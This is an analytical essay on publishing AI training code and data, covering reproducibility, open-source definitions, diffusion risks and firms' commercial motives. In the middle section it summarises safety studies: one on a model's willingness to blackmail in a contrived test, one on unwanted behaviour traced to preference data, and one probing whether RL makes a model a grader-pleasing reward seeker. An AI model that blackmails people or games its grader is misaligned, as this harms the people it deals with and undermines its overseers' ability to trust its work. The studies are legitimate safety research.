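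An exact re-run requires more than a complete list of settings. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently, and over many steps these differences make two runs diverge. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) presents a training framework that avoids this problem. The same configuration always gives bit-for-bit identical results, even if the run stops and resumes. Marin later adopted the framework. Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* calls complete reproducibility "a formidable engineering problem" because developers have to control every source of variation.

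### Changing one thing at a time

A public record of a training run lets other people look for mistakes, sometimes before the run is over. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had many more loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training error) than its 8-billion-parameter predecessor. The Marin team recalls that outsiders following the run offered plenty of advice but disagreed, with some saying the model was doomed and others thinking the spikes looked acceptable.

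An ablation is a controlled experiment in which a researcher trains two models that differ in one respect and compares them. Lübbering and colleagues argue that existing frameworks make this needlessly hard. To test a new architecture, a researcher typically has to copy the framework's code, alter the training loop and add new settings by hand, and any of those edits may introduce an unintended difference. Their framework, Modalities, describes the whole experiment in one configuration file, built from 93 interchangeable components. A researcher can replace a single component, and a reader can compare the two files to see what changed. The design is sensible, but they tested the software's speed and whether its models learned normally, not whether it helped other groups reproduce more results.

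Ablations also need a known starting point, which open-weight models don't provide. Ettinger and colleagues report that all the leading open studies of reinforcement learning started from models whose earlier training data was secret. Some found that rewards unrelated to the right answer improved scores as much as correct rewards did. One explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions, so almost any further training would lead them to produce the answers. Nobody could check this properly without the training data. Ai2 therefore released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, called RL-Zero, along with the code and a set of problems from which it had removed overlaps with the earlier training data. A researcher who sees the same effect there can largely rule out leaked test questions as the cause.

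### How training produces behaviour

Much of the research that interests the fully open projects concerns the training process. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's paper on the previous generation of its models, cites studies of how models memorise text and acquire concepts, all of which used material from fully open projects. Safety researchers have a particular reason to want this material, because tests on a finished model can reveal that it deceives or threatens people, but tracing the behaviour to its source usually requires access to the training process.

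In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind used Olmo's open post-training to investigate a problem in Google's own Gemini. The sample answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of post-training, often come from another model. Deleting the sample answers that display a bad habit is a surprisingly poor way to stop the trained model from picking it up. Engels and Nanda studied three traits that Gemini had after fine-tuning and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test.

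Engels and Nanda compared the Gemini and Olmo pipelines piece by piece to find the source of the traits. For date confusion and blackmail, it was largely the teacher. The trait disappeared when they had a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts, but it survived when they deleted those prompts. Evidently, the remaining examples were enough to pass the trait on, and the other teacher's answers counteracted it. The result was less clear for negative emotion, and they still don't know which features of the remaining data carry the traits.

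Ai2's openness thus helped researchers at another company answer a question about a closed model. But Gemini's training is private, so nobody outside Google can repeat that half of the comparison.

Other groups have worked on Olmo alone. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traced unwanted behaviour to individual pairs of better and worse answers used in preference training. Goodfire then tested fixes that preserved the general gains from that stage. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), from Georgia Tech, EleutherAI and elsewhere, studied where a model learns to interpret people's beliefs and feelings. They sorted samples of Olmo 3's training text into 576 combinations of topic and format, then estimated how much each influenced the model's scores on four benchmarks. To check the estimates, they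 made the model unlearn the text that seemed most important. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, the main finding was that personal writing with a lot of dialogue had an outsized influence.

These studies depended on Olmo's data at least as much as on its code. They are good evidence for publishing the whole process, but little evidence for the scientific value of a library such as DeepGEMM, which anyone can use without learning how DeepSeek trained a particular model.

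### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The question of how much a developer must release also occupied the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under version 1.0 of its AI definition, the Open Source Initiative requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make those freedoms practical, the developer has to release the system in "the preferred form to make modifications", which has three parts:

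- **Code:** all the source code used to train and run the system, under an approved licence. It has to specify fully how the developer processed the data and carried out the training. Where they exist, this includes the settings, the testing code, the tokeniser, the code that searched for good settings, and the inference code.
- **Parameters:** the weights, possibly with important intermediate checkpoints and the final state of the optimiser.
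- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data and say where to get whatever is public or for sale, but need not hand over data that it cannot legally share.

Even a release labeled "open source weights" must include the code and data information used to produce the weights, so a developer can't avoid these requirements by publishing less under that label.

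The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires source code in its definition of ordinary open-source software because programmers need it to fix bugs. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, the OSI asks what someone would need to fix a faulty AI system. After consulting developers and researchers, it settled on the software that prepares the data, the software that trains the system, the resulting parameters, and all the data that the developer can legally share. Ordinary open-source software doesn't have to come with a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, because compilers are standardised. Training code isn't standardised, so an outsider can't simply substitute another version.

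The most contentious part of the OSI's open-source AI definition was its treatment of data. Volunteers who analysed existing systems judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a model than the training data itself. Critics replied that without all the data, nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a system. The OSI answered that a stricter rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where privacy law prevents data sharing, and confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also noted that even a system's creators struggle to repeat its training reliably, and that the OSI's definition of open-source software doesn't require full reproducibility either.

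Both sides have a point, because they want different things. Running the same code on another hospital's records is a way to adapt a hospital's model, but not a way to test a published result, since a different outcome could come from the different data. The stricter standard that Lambert and Recht prefer is therefore the right one for reproducibility, and a model can meet the OSI's definition without meeting that standard.

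When volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and Google's older T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The OSI treats these results as part of drafting the definition and does not certify models.

DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025. Many people called it open source, and its licence gave them some reason to. The OSI forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the MIT licence covered both the weights and the code in R1's repository, whereas DeepSeek had at first released V3's weights under its own licence. But the licence covered only what DeepSeek published, and DeepSeek had kept its training code and data private. The Open Data Institute (ODI) in London reported that an OSI analyst had confirmed that the model did not meet the OSI's definition.

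The libraries that DeepSeek released that February didn't change this, because they don't specify how it filtered R1's data or ran its reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* praises them as an infrastructure success but states plainly that the model is not open-source AI. A contributor from the European Open Source AI Index considered the DeepSeek family "too closed to enable serious auditing or scientific scrutiny". Hugging Face set out to rebuild the missing pieces.

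### Who can afford to check

The obvious objection is that few people can run the code. Even a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model cost millions of dollars to train. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run relied on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, concedes in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that most academic groups and even most companies cannot do work near the frontier. Recht, who supports these projects, considers compute their hardest problem and complains that small innovations on small models currently have no impact.

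The open projects reply that researchers can learn much from small runs. The smallest model in Ai2's new Olmicro suite has 275 million parameters, and Ai2 needs about a day to pretrain it on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. That is about 192 chip-hours, which would cost less than $2,000 even at $10 per chip-hour. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, takes about a week on 16 such machines. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points.

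According to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Marin's Delphi suite lets the team predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. The training error of a later run with 129 billion parameters came within 1% of the team's public forecast. Such forecasts are useful to sceptics because a team that commits to a forecast in advance can't pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

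However, training error is easier to predict than particular abilities. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models often do no better than chance on some tasks, and that the differences between them can be too small to distinguish from noise. They had to develop substitute measures before small runs could guide decisions about large ones. A small run can therefore show which data mix lowers the error, but it may reveal nothing about an ability that only larger models have.

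Many checks don't require training a model from scratch. Ai2 offers a 150-billion-token sample of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, about a fortieth of the whole, and researchers can also resume training from an intermediate checkpoint with one setting changed. Marin's data pipeline allows a check that requires no training. The team divided its text into 200 groups by topic and quality. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes just over 1,000 small training runs that the team used to estimate how much of each group to include. Marin published data from those runs, so a statistician who doubts the estimate can redo the analysis.

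Released checkpoints let students investigate some safety questions. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a project from a course called ARENA. Apollo Research and OpenAI had developed a test for whether reinforcement learning makes a model aim to satisfy its grader rather than do the task. They took checkpoints from different points in training, taught each one the preferences of the grader and of another authority, and tracked which preferences it followed. vigji tried this on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The result suggests that the effect is not universal, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because Olmo is a different model with different training.

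Small runs and partial checks are least useful for testing the infrastructure code itself. An error that appears only when thousands of chips exchange gradients won't show up on one eight-chip machine. To find it, most outsiders would have to read the code and the developer's logs.

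## The case that released code spreads the ability to train large models

The few outsiders who have thousands of chips can use released code to train large models of their own, as well as look for errors in it. Some AI policy researchers think this matters more than any gain in reproducibility, and they worry about who will do the training.

### Copying GPT-2

Shevlane's 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, examines what happened when OpenAI tried to share less of its work. In 2019 the company announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions for months because it feared people would use them for disinformation. Shevlane interviewed some of the outsiders who built copies in the meantime.

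Connor Leahy, an undergraduate who had never worked with this type of model or with Google's chips, spent about 200 hours trying to copy OpenAI's model. He started from code that OpenAI had published, which he described as "basically 80% of what you need", and Google lent him computing power that he valued at about $43,000. His copy was much weaker than the original, which another researcher attributed to too little training data and probably some wrong settings, and he decided not to release it. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came closer, publishing a full-size copy in August 2019 before OpenAI had released its own full-size model. They used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though Gokaslan said they wasted most of it and that a patient person could train one such model for under $10,000.

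Nvidia published its Megatron-LM code the same month. According to Gokaslan, training a model like GPT-2 had until then required writing far more code for Nvidia's chips than for Google's. He told Shevlane that a high school student with Megatron and enough money could train such a model.

This is an informed guess, not a test result. Gokaslan had trained his own copy on Google's chips, without Megatron, and he was talking about a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had more than 100 times as many. Leahy, who by then was trying to replicate GPT-3 with the EleutherAI group, said that GPT-2 had been a matter of plugging parts together, but that he could never have built GPT-3 alone. His group combined Megatron with DeepSpeed, a free library from Microsoft. The two didn't work together right away, but he thought "five to 10 good engineers" could handle the remaining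 problems.

A small group of volunteers could attempt to train GPT-3, though a high school student could not have done it. The volunteers lacked hardware. In April 2021 they were waiting for hundreds of chips that their sponsor had ordered during a global shortage, and the model they released in February 2022 was about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

### What free code supplies

An artifact here is a product of AI research or development, such as a trained model, its training code, a dataset or an algorithm. An artifact diffuses when someone new acquires it by downloading it, stealing it or building an equivalent. In this sense, GPT-2 diffused to Brown University before OpenAI released the full model. Megatron's code diffused to everyone with an internet connection as soon as Nvidia posted it, and it then made models like GPT-2 easier to build. Publishing one artifact can therefore speed up the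 diffusion of another that its owner has withheld.

To train a large model, a developer needs chips, skilled people and time. Free code reduces the need for skilled people and time, though it doesn't supply chips. A team that downloads a working framework doesn't have to invent a way of dividing the model among thousands of chips, or spend months writing and debugging the software. It still needs engineers to adapt the framework to its own cluster, but it needs fewer of them, and they can be less experienced.

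The benefit of efficient code also grows with the amount of hardware its user has. A framework that doubles utilisation gives the owner of 10,000 chips the equivalent of 10,000 more, and the owner of eight chips the equivalent of eight more. So most of the benefit goes to organisations with large clusters, especially those without good software of their own. EleutherAI's sponsor, CoreWeave, was one of these. It had begun as a Bitcoin mining company and owned many Nvidia chips, but according to Leahy it had no machine-learning engineers who could work out what large training runs required. A cloud company or a government computing centre could be in the same position today. A frontier lab, which has developed its own framework over many years, would gain much less from somebody else's.

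### Access and performance

Someone who makes training cheaper for everyone helps the leaders as well as the followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of the result. A developer who invests i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price and speed of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance

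p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_a depends on the efficiency of the algorithms. Both functions improve over time. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5.

Such improvements lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also let a developer train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect).

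Infrastructure code fits into this model because it can raise utilisation, which gives developers more useful operations per dollar. Suppose three developers have $100 million, $6 million and $1 million to spend on a training run, and a model needs $10 million of compute at 20% utilisation to acquire ability X. New software raises utilisation to 40%, which cuts the cost of X to $5 million. The table shows how much compute each developer can afford, as a multiple of the amount needed for X.

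| Budget | All developers at 20% | Only the largest at 40% | All developers at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| $6 million | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| $1 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If everyone starts at 20% and gets the new software at the same time, the developer with $6 million can train a model with ability X (the access effect). The developer with $100 million can train a model with twice as much compute as before (the performance effect), and still has almost 17 times as much compute as its nearest rival. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will tend to discover new abilities first and can keep their advantage even while older abilities spread.

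But they reach this conclusion by assuming that everyone has equal access to improvements, and they later drop the assumption. Frontier labs had become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader already has the better software and keeps it private, the table's middle column shows the situation before publication. When someone publishes equivalent software, the developer with $6 million acquires ability X and the leader gains nothing. The leader's advantage in compute falls from 33 times to 17 times.

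A release has the most effect on who can train what when it is a free version of something the leading labs already have, because it then produces only the access effect. A method that is new to everybody produces both effects, and the leaders may benefit more from it in absolute terms.

Better software can lower the cost only so far. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and at that point ability X in the example would still cost $2 million, so the developer with $1 million would have only half of what it needs. Less precise arithmetic can raise a chip's peak speed, but that also has a limit. Further large reductions have to come from cheaper chips or better algorithms. Diminishing returns, however, help smaller developers catch up, because doubling the leader's compute does not double what its model can do. Where performance on a task has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, the leader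 eventually can't improve any further.

### The argument for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in a book-length essay in June 2024 that labs should guard their training methods at least as urgently as their weights. The essay forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most knowledge work at least as well as people, by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this forecast depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, but the case for secrecy doesn't require that exact date.

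Aschenbrenner argued in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* that a thief would gain little from the weights of a 2024 model, because they would soon be obsolete. But the methods for building much stronger models were already under development, and a rival who obtained them could use them for years. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. If American labs kept their methods secret, he argued, they could over several years build up an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' compute costs by perhaps a factor of three.

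At threefold a year, a 100-fold advantage takes about four years to accumulate, and the full advantage exists only if the rival discovers nothing useful in that time, which is doubtful. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that the country should protect its AI intellectual property across the "full pipeline", but also warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests solely on theft. In Toner's view, Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative. A secret keeps a rival behind only until the rival finds it independently or finds something as good, which may take far less than four years.

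*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed recent work on how to keep such secrets. It extends an earlier RAND framework for protecting weights to techniques and design know-how, and describes five levels of security, from ordinary good practice to isolated facilities with intensively vetted staff. It treats know-how separately because a thief can use a stolen training method on every later model, whereas a stolen weight file provides only one. In the paper's words, know-how represents "the capacity to build frontier AI". It adds that a stolen method is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it. It takes no position on which methods labs should keep secret and which they should publish.

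Aschenbrenner, Toner and the RAND researchers are mainly concerned with theft and leaks, but their reasoning also applies to publication, because a method helps a rival just as much whether the rival steals it or downloads it.

### Misuse and a shorter lead

People who worry about released code often run together two dangers that involve different users and different software.

One danger is that newcomers will misuse the models they train. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons, to appear first in models from the largest developers. Governments and companies then have some time to prepare before many others can train similar models, and they can use the leading models to build defences. Anything that makes training cheaper shortens that period. The lost time matters most where attack is easier than defence, which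 may be the case in biology.

Code for very large training runs is a small part of this danger, because a criminal gang doesn't have thousands of chips to run it on. It would more likely download an open-weight model and adapt it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference methods because a small team, or even one person, can afford to use them to strengthen a public model. For misuse, an open post-training framework such as Ai2's Open Instruct is therefore a greater concern than a pipeline schedule such as DeepSeek's DualPipe.

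The other danger is that released code helps rivals who already have large clusters catch up with careful developers. These rivals can directly use software that raises utilisation across thousands of chips. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would force developers to race.

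A rough calculation suggests how much released code helps a rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress has multiplied effective compute by about three each year, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Together, these increase effective compute 15-fold each year, so it doubles about every three months. Software that doubles a rival's efficiency therefore saves it about three months. Generalized tensor parallelism runs at 1.05 to 1.55 times the speed of Nvidia's earlier software, so it would save a rival that was using that software between a week and two months. One release of this size wouldn't close a two-year gap, but several might matter a great deal if the gap is already down to a few months.

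This worry depends on the leader being more careful than its pursuers. Even if it isn't, efficient public code could speed up the whole field and leave the world less time to prepare for advanced AI, whether or not any developer overtakes another. Shevlane reports that some researchers had this concern about OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which they considered more dangerous than the model because it showed everyone how much they could gain from scale. OpenAI's staff discussed this beforehand and delayed the paper by some months.

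### Is it only generic engineering?

Many engineers would consider this case overstated. A library that moves data between chips doesn't reveal how to make a model more intelligent. The main ways of dividing a model across chips have been public for years, and a competent team could write its own code to do it. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that compute was by far the scarcest ingredient of GPT-3, because the model's design closely resembled GPT-2's and its data was less difficult to assemble. The employee contrasted it with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which relied more on an algorithmic "secret sauce". If that is right, free code removes a smaller obstacle than the shortage of compute, which remains.

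Those who worry about diffusion can answer that generic software may still be hard to write. Leahy wanted five to ten good engineers for GPT-3 even with Megatron and DeepSpeed already available. The RAND researchers' examples of valuable insights include ZeRO, FlashAttention (a faster attention kernel), and vLLM's method of managing the KV cache. All three are infrastructure, and they look generic today partly because their inventors published them.

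A delay of a few months can also add substantially to a short lead. A second OpenAI employee described the compute barrier around GPT-3 as "tiny" and expected it to last a year at best. On that estimate, three months of extra engineering would have lengthened OpenAI's period of control by a quarter.

The focus on weights in past debates also does not show that code is harmless. Shevlane found that people who wanted to limit the spread of AI tended to start with what they could practically control and then treat it as the main source of risk. People argued about OpenAI's weights because the company could withhold them.

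The engineers are right about mature software. Withdrawing Megatron's 2019 code now would hinder nobody, because every serious developer already has it or something better. The argument that released code spreads the ability to train large models is stronger for new software that a rival would otherwise need months to develop. It is strongest when that rival has plenty of chips but few people who have run a large cluster.

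Rising costs will probably reduce the number of such rivals. Leahy and the Brown students got their compute as a favour from a cloud provider, but the first OpenAI employee expected that nobody could do this if experiments came to cost billions of dollars. Free code would then do little for students and volunteers, and would mainly benefit the governments and large companies that could still afford the chips.

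## Why large firms give their training frameworks away

The companies that can still afford the chips also write much of the free code. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Meta have all paid engineers to develop training software that their competitors can download. They probably do this because publishing the software increases demand for their products or lowers their own costs, rather than mainly to help academics check results or newcomers catch up. If so, the benefits to science and newcomers will last only as long as publishing remains profitable.

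### Selling chips

Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, named Megatron. In *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an Interconnects interview recorded in January 2026, he recalls that when the transformer (the design behind today's language models) appeared in 2017, some other companies claimed that people couldn't build one with Nvidia's technology. Nvidia started Megatron to prove them wrong. Ease of use wasn't a goal, and users complained that the software was hard to work with. About four teams at Nvidia now share the engineering.

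The purpose hasn't changed much. Catanzaro says Nvidia doesn't need to control the market for training software, but it does care about "putting our products forward in the best light". For example, its chips are very fast with 4-bit numbers, but such coarse numbers introduce rounding errors that make it difficult to train a strong model. Customers can't benefit from that speed without software that copes with the errors. Nvidia's engineers put their solutions into Megatron and a companion library, Transformer Engine, both public. Catanzaro admits that much of Nvidia's software is still so cumbersome that people give up before getting the hardware's full speed.

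Nvidia also publishes its own Nemotron models, along with datasets and training methods. About 500 people work on them more or less full-time. Catanzaro says this is "actually a business decision", not charity. Nvidia's chip designers need to know which number formats and model designs people will use, and customers such as Meta can't tell them everything, because that knowledge is expensive to acquire and companies guard it closely. Nvidia therefore trains large models to find out for itself.

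It could do that in private, but it publishes the results because it expects to sell more computers when more people build and use AI.

### Free software and expensive chips

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Chips and training software are complements, so a chip maker might want the software to be free.

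Suppose a chip maker sells clusters of chips for $30 million each, of which $20 million is profit. With working software, a cluster would be worth $45 million to one customer, $38 million to a second and $32 million to a third. If another firm sells the only such software for $10 million, the total price is $40 million, so only the first customer buys and the chip maker makes a $20 million profit.

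Now suppose the chip maker spends $15 million writing equivalent software and gives it away. All three customers buy clusters, and it earns $60 million, or $45 million after paying for the software. If it charged $10 million for the software instead, it would again have only one customer and earn $15 million after development costs. It could charge $2 million without losing a customer, but it could collect the same amount by raising the price of a cluster by $2 million, without the trouble of selling licences.

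The strategy fails if the software works equally well on a competitor's chips and customers buy those instead. If two of the three customers did that, the chip maker would earn $5 million, less than it earned before writing any software. So it has good reason to tune its free software to its own hardware. For example, Nvidia's generalized tensor parallelism is public but is best suited to Nvidia's newest racks.

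Efficient software can also reduce chip sales, because a customer with a fixed amount of work needs fewer chips. Code that makes training 1.5 times as fast cuts the number needed by a third. The chip maker then sells more only if customers increase their use of AI by more than half. The Linux Foundation's *DeepSeek Proves It* predicts that they will, comparing AI to electricity, which people use more of when it is cheaper.

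In May 2026, however, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that doubling the company's prices would hardly reduce use and that cutting them further would hardly increase it, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). The newspaper that published the article obtained a leaked record of the meeting, and an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed that it was genuine. But Liang was talking about what one company charges its users. The compute used in frontier training has kept growing even though algorithms have become more efficient, so Nvidia can reasonably expect its largest customers to spend any savings on bigger models.

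### Renting out computers

Google is in a similar position to the chip maker in the example, except that it earns money from its AI chips largely by renting them out through its cloud business. Those chips don't run CUDA, the Nvidia programming system that many researchers learned on. Google therefore has to provide an alternative, so it offers JAX, a free library for numerical computing, and MaxText, a framework built on JAX. Retraining Olmo 3 in MaxText was a way to advertise that alternative.

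The same explanation fits Microsoft less well. Microsoft also rents out chips, and people who train large models with its free DeepSpeed library might do so on its cloud. But DeepSpeed works on anyone's Nvidia chips, and EleutherAI used it while relying on hardware from CoreWeave, a competing cloud company. Microsoft needed the library anyway to train its own 17-billion-parameter model, Turing-NLG, in 2020, and publishing it brought the researchers recognition and outside testers.

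### Independence and standards

Meta has no large chip or cloud business. When it released PyTorch in 2017, the leading machine-learning library was Google's TensorFlow, and a company that built all its AI on TensorFlow would have depended on a competitor's decisions about what to support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in an open letter in July 2024. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and said he didn't want a competitor's closed AI to limit it again. The letter was about Meta's Llama models, but the same reasoning applies to a library.

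Publishing PyTorch allowed it to become a standard, which gave Meta advantages beyond the independence that a private library would also have provided. Meta's engineers can immediately use research done elsewhere in PyTorch, new employees already know the tools, and chip makers adapt their products to PyTorch at their own expense. Meta evidently cared more about wide adoption than about formal control, since in 2022 it handed the project to a foundation whose board includes several of its competitors.

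Nvidia learned the value of a standard from CUDA. Catanzaro first tried CUDA as a graduate student at Berkeley in 2006, after Nvidia's chief scientist visited to promote it. He rewrote a piece of machine-learning code in about fifteen minutes, and it ran about 200 times faster than his version for an ordinary processor. Nathan Lambert, who conducted the interview and helped develop Olmo 3, suggested that Nvidia benefits when researchers work on its chips rather than AMD's. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia welcomes competition but is "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community".

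### DeepSeek's Open Source Week

DeepSeek doesn't sell chips or rent out clusters, yet it organised the best-known release of AI infrastructure code. TechNode reported that the company announced on X on Friday 21 February 2025 that it would publish five code repositories the following week, one a day. It published eight, because it released several together on the Thursday and Friday, and it added a surprise on the Saturday.

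| Date | Release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 24 February | FlashMLA | Attention kernel for the decode phase on Nvidia's Hopper chips |
| Tuesday 25 February | DeepEP | Sending tokens between experts |
| Wednesday 26 February | DeepGEMM | 8-bit matrix multiplication |
| Thursday 27 February | DualPipe, EPLB and performance records | Pipeline schedule, balancing of experts, and data on how V3 and R1 overlap communication with calculation |
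| Friday 28 February | 3FS and smallpond | Storage and data processing |
| Saturday 1 March | Overview of the V3 and R1 inference system | Description of the system, with operating figures |

DeepSeek (2025) described the releases as production-tested "humble building blocks of our online service". Its stated reason for sharing them was idealistic: "every line shared becomes collective momentum that accelerates the journey". The announcement mentioned neither customers nor revenue. Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) reports that more than 5,000 GitHub users had bookmarked FlashMLA within six hours.

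In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, an interviewer asked Liang how DeepSeek could protect its position if competitors copied its published inventions. Liang answered that secrecy offers only temporary protection, as OpenAI's rivals had shown by catching up, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that the company lost nothing by publishing, while its engineers found it rewarding to see others follow their work.

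Speaking to investors two years later, he presented openness as good business too. According to 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), he said it gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together, and that keeping the team stable was the one thing he could not compromise on. Investors presumably wanted to hear a business case, but the two accounts agree about how openness affects staff. They also help explain why DeepSeek publishes libraries as well as weights, since an engineer who spends months on a communication library gets little public credit if only the finished model is visible.

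### Help from Tencent

Publishing code can also bring in free labour. Two months after Open Source Week, DeepSeek thanked Tencent's network engineers for making DeepEP up to 30% faster.

Tencent stood to benefit from the work because DeepEP ran poorly on its AI clusters, leaving costly chips idle while they waited for data. DeepSeek had designed DeepEP for InfiniBand, a type of network equipment that Nvidia dominates, whereas Tencent had built its clusters on a form of Ethernet called RoCE. Lu reports in *Tencent's quiet collaboration with DeepSeek enhances AI model performance* that Tencent considered InfiniBand more expensive and its supply less secure.

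TechNode's *DeepSeek credits Tencent for major performance boost in open source framework DeepEP* (2025) describes two bottlenecks Tencent found in DeepEP. The software underused dual-port network cards, and the CPU took too long to coordinate transfers. Tencent let the AI chips manage the transfers directly, which doubled DeepEP's speed on RoCE networks and made it 30% faster on InfiniBand networks. It then used the new version to train its Hunyuan model and contributed the changes to the public project.

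Both companies gained, as did other Chinese companies that use RoCE. A Tencent engineer told Lu that a 10% gain in training performance cuts the cost of training by 10%. That is roughly true when the whole training run gets faster, but a 30% faster communication library cuts the cost by much less than 30%, because the chips spend only part of their time waiting for transfers.

Tencent has since contributed to other public projects. In July 2026 vLLM (2026) added kernels from HPC-Ops, the library Tencent's Hunyuan team developed for its own production service. Anyone who runs Tencent's Hy3 model on vLLM can now use the same fast kernels, which makes the model more attractive.

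Outside help creates work, because somebody has to answer questions, review changes and keep the software working for users with different hardware. Lambert told Catanzaro he was glad that Ai2's repositories weren't more popular, because its researchers would have to support them and couldn't cope. Nvidia can afford four teams for Megatron, but at a small lab a successful public project may take the best engineers away from their research.

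### Lambert's shared-cost argument

Sharing may save a group of labs more than any one of them gains from outside contributions. Lambert (2026) made this argument about China in May, in *How open model ecosystems compound*. He cites rough estimates from Ai2 and the research group Epoch AI that about 80% of the compute behind a leading model goes into research and development, and only about 20% into the final training run. If they are right, a lab can save a great deal of compute by learning from other labs' experiments.

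A lab with $100 million for compute would spend about $80 million on experiments and $20 million on the final run. If published work allowed it to skip a quarter of its experiments, it would save $20 million, enough to pay for another final run. According to Lambert, Chinese labs make these savings possible by writing very detailed technical reports and deliberately sharing knowledge, so they avoid paying twice for the same research or infrastructure work. He thinks this could help them keep going for longer than outsiders expect. American labs can read the same reports but tend to learn less from them because their own work is some months ahead.

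Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point in 2025. According to Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, he thinks the leading American labs all do much the same work in isolation and learn from one another mainly by hiring each other's staff.

In The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang complains that far too many Chinese companies are building their own large models. He says that "every player does the same thing", which spreads resources thin, and that America has perhaps three such companies.

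These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Chinese labs could be saving on engineering while duplicating one another's models. A published kernel saves other labs from writing their own, but each company that wants its own model still has to pay for a final training run and much of its data. Liang said that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, work that open infrastructure code does little to reduce. Lambert's argument is plausible, but the 80% figure measures only how much labs could save, not how many experiments Chinese labs have skipped because of something a competitor published.

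### When publishing stops paying

Lambert sees a threat to this arrangement from companies that take open tools, improve them privately and sell the result. His examples from 2026 are Tinker, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, and Lab, from Prime Intellect. Both help people train open models but are partly closed. A company that makes money from training tools has a reason to keep its best ones private. Lambert adds that nobody had yet published a complete method for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, which is among the things customers most want.

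A company can also stop releasing its work openly when its strategy changes. Interconnect argues that Meta released its Llama models because it was behind and wanted to weaken the leaders' advantage. By January 2026, Lambert was saying that Zuckerberg had changed his mind about open models. Lambert also says that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that companies find it hard to keep paying for them just to make a complementary product cheap. PyTorch, however, is still public. Maintaining a library costs far less than training a new model every few months, and Meta still benefits when everyone else uses the same tools.

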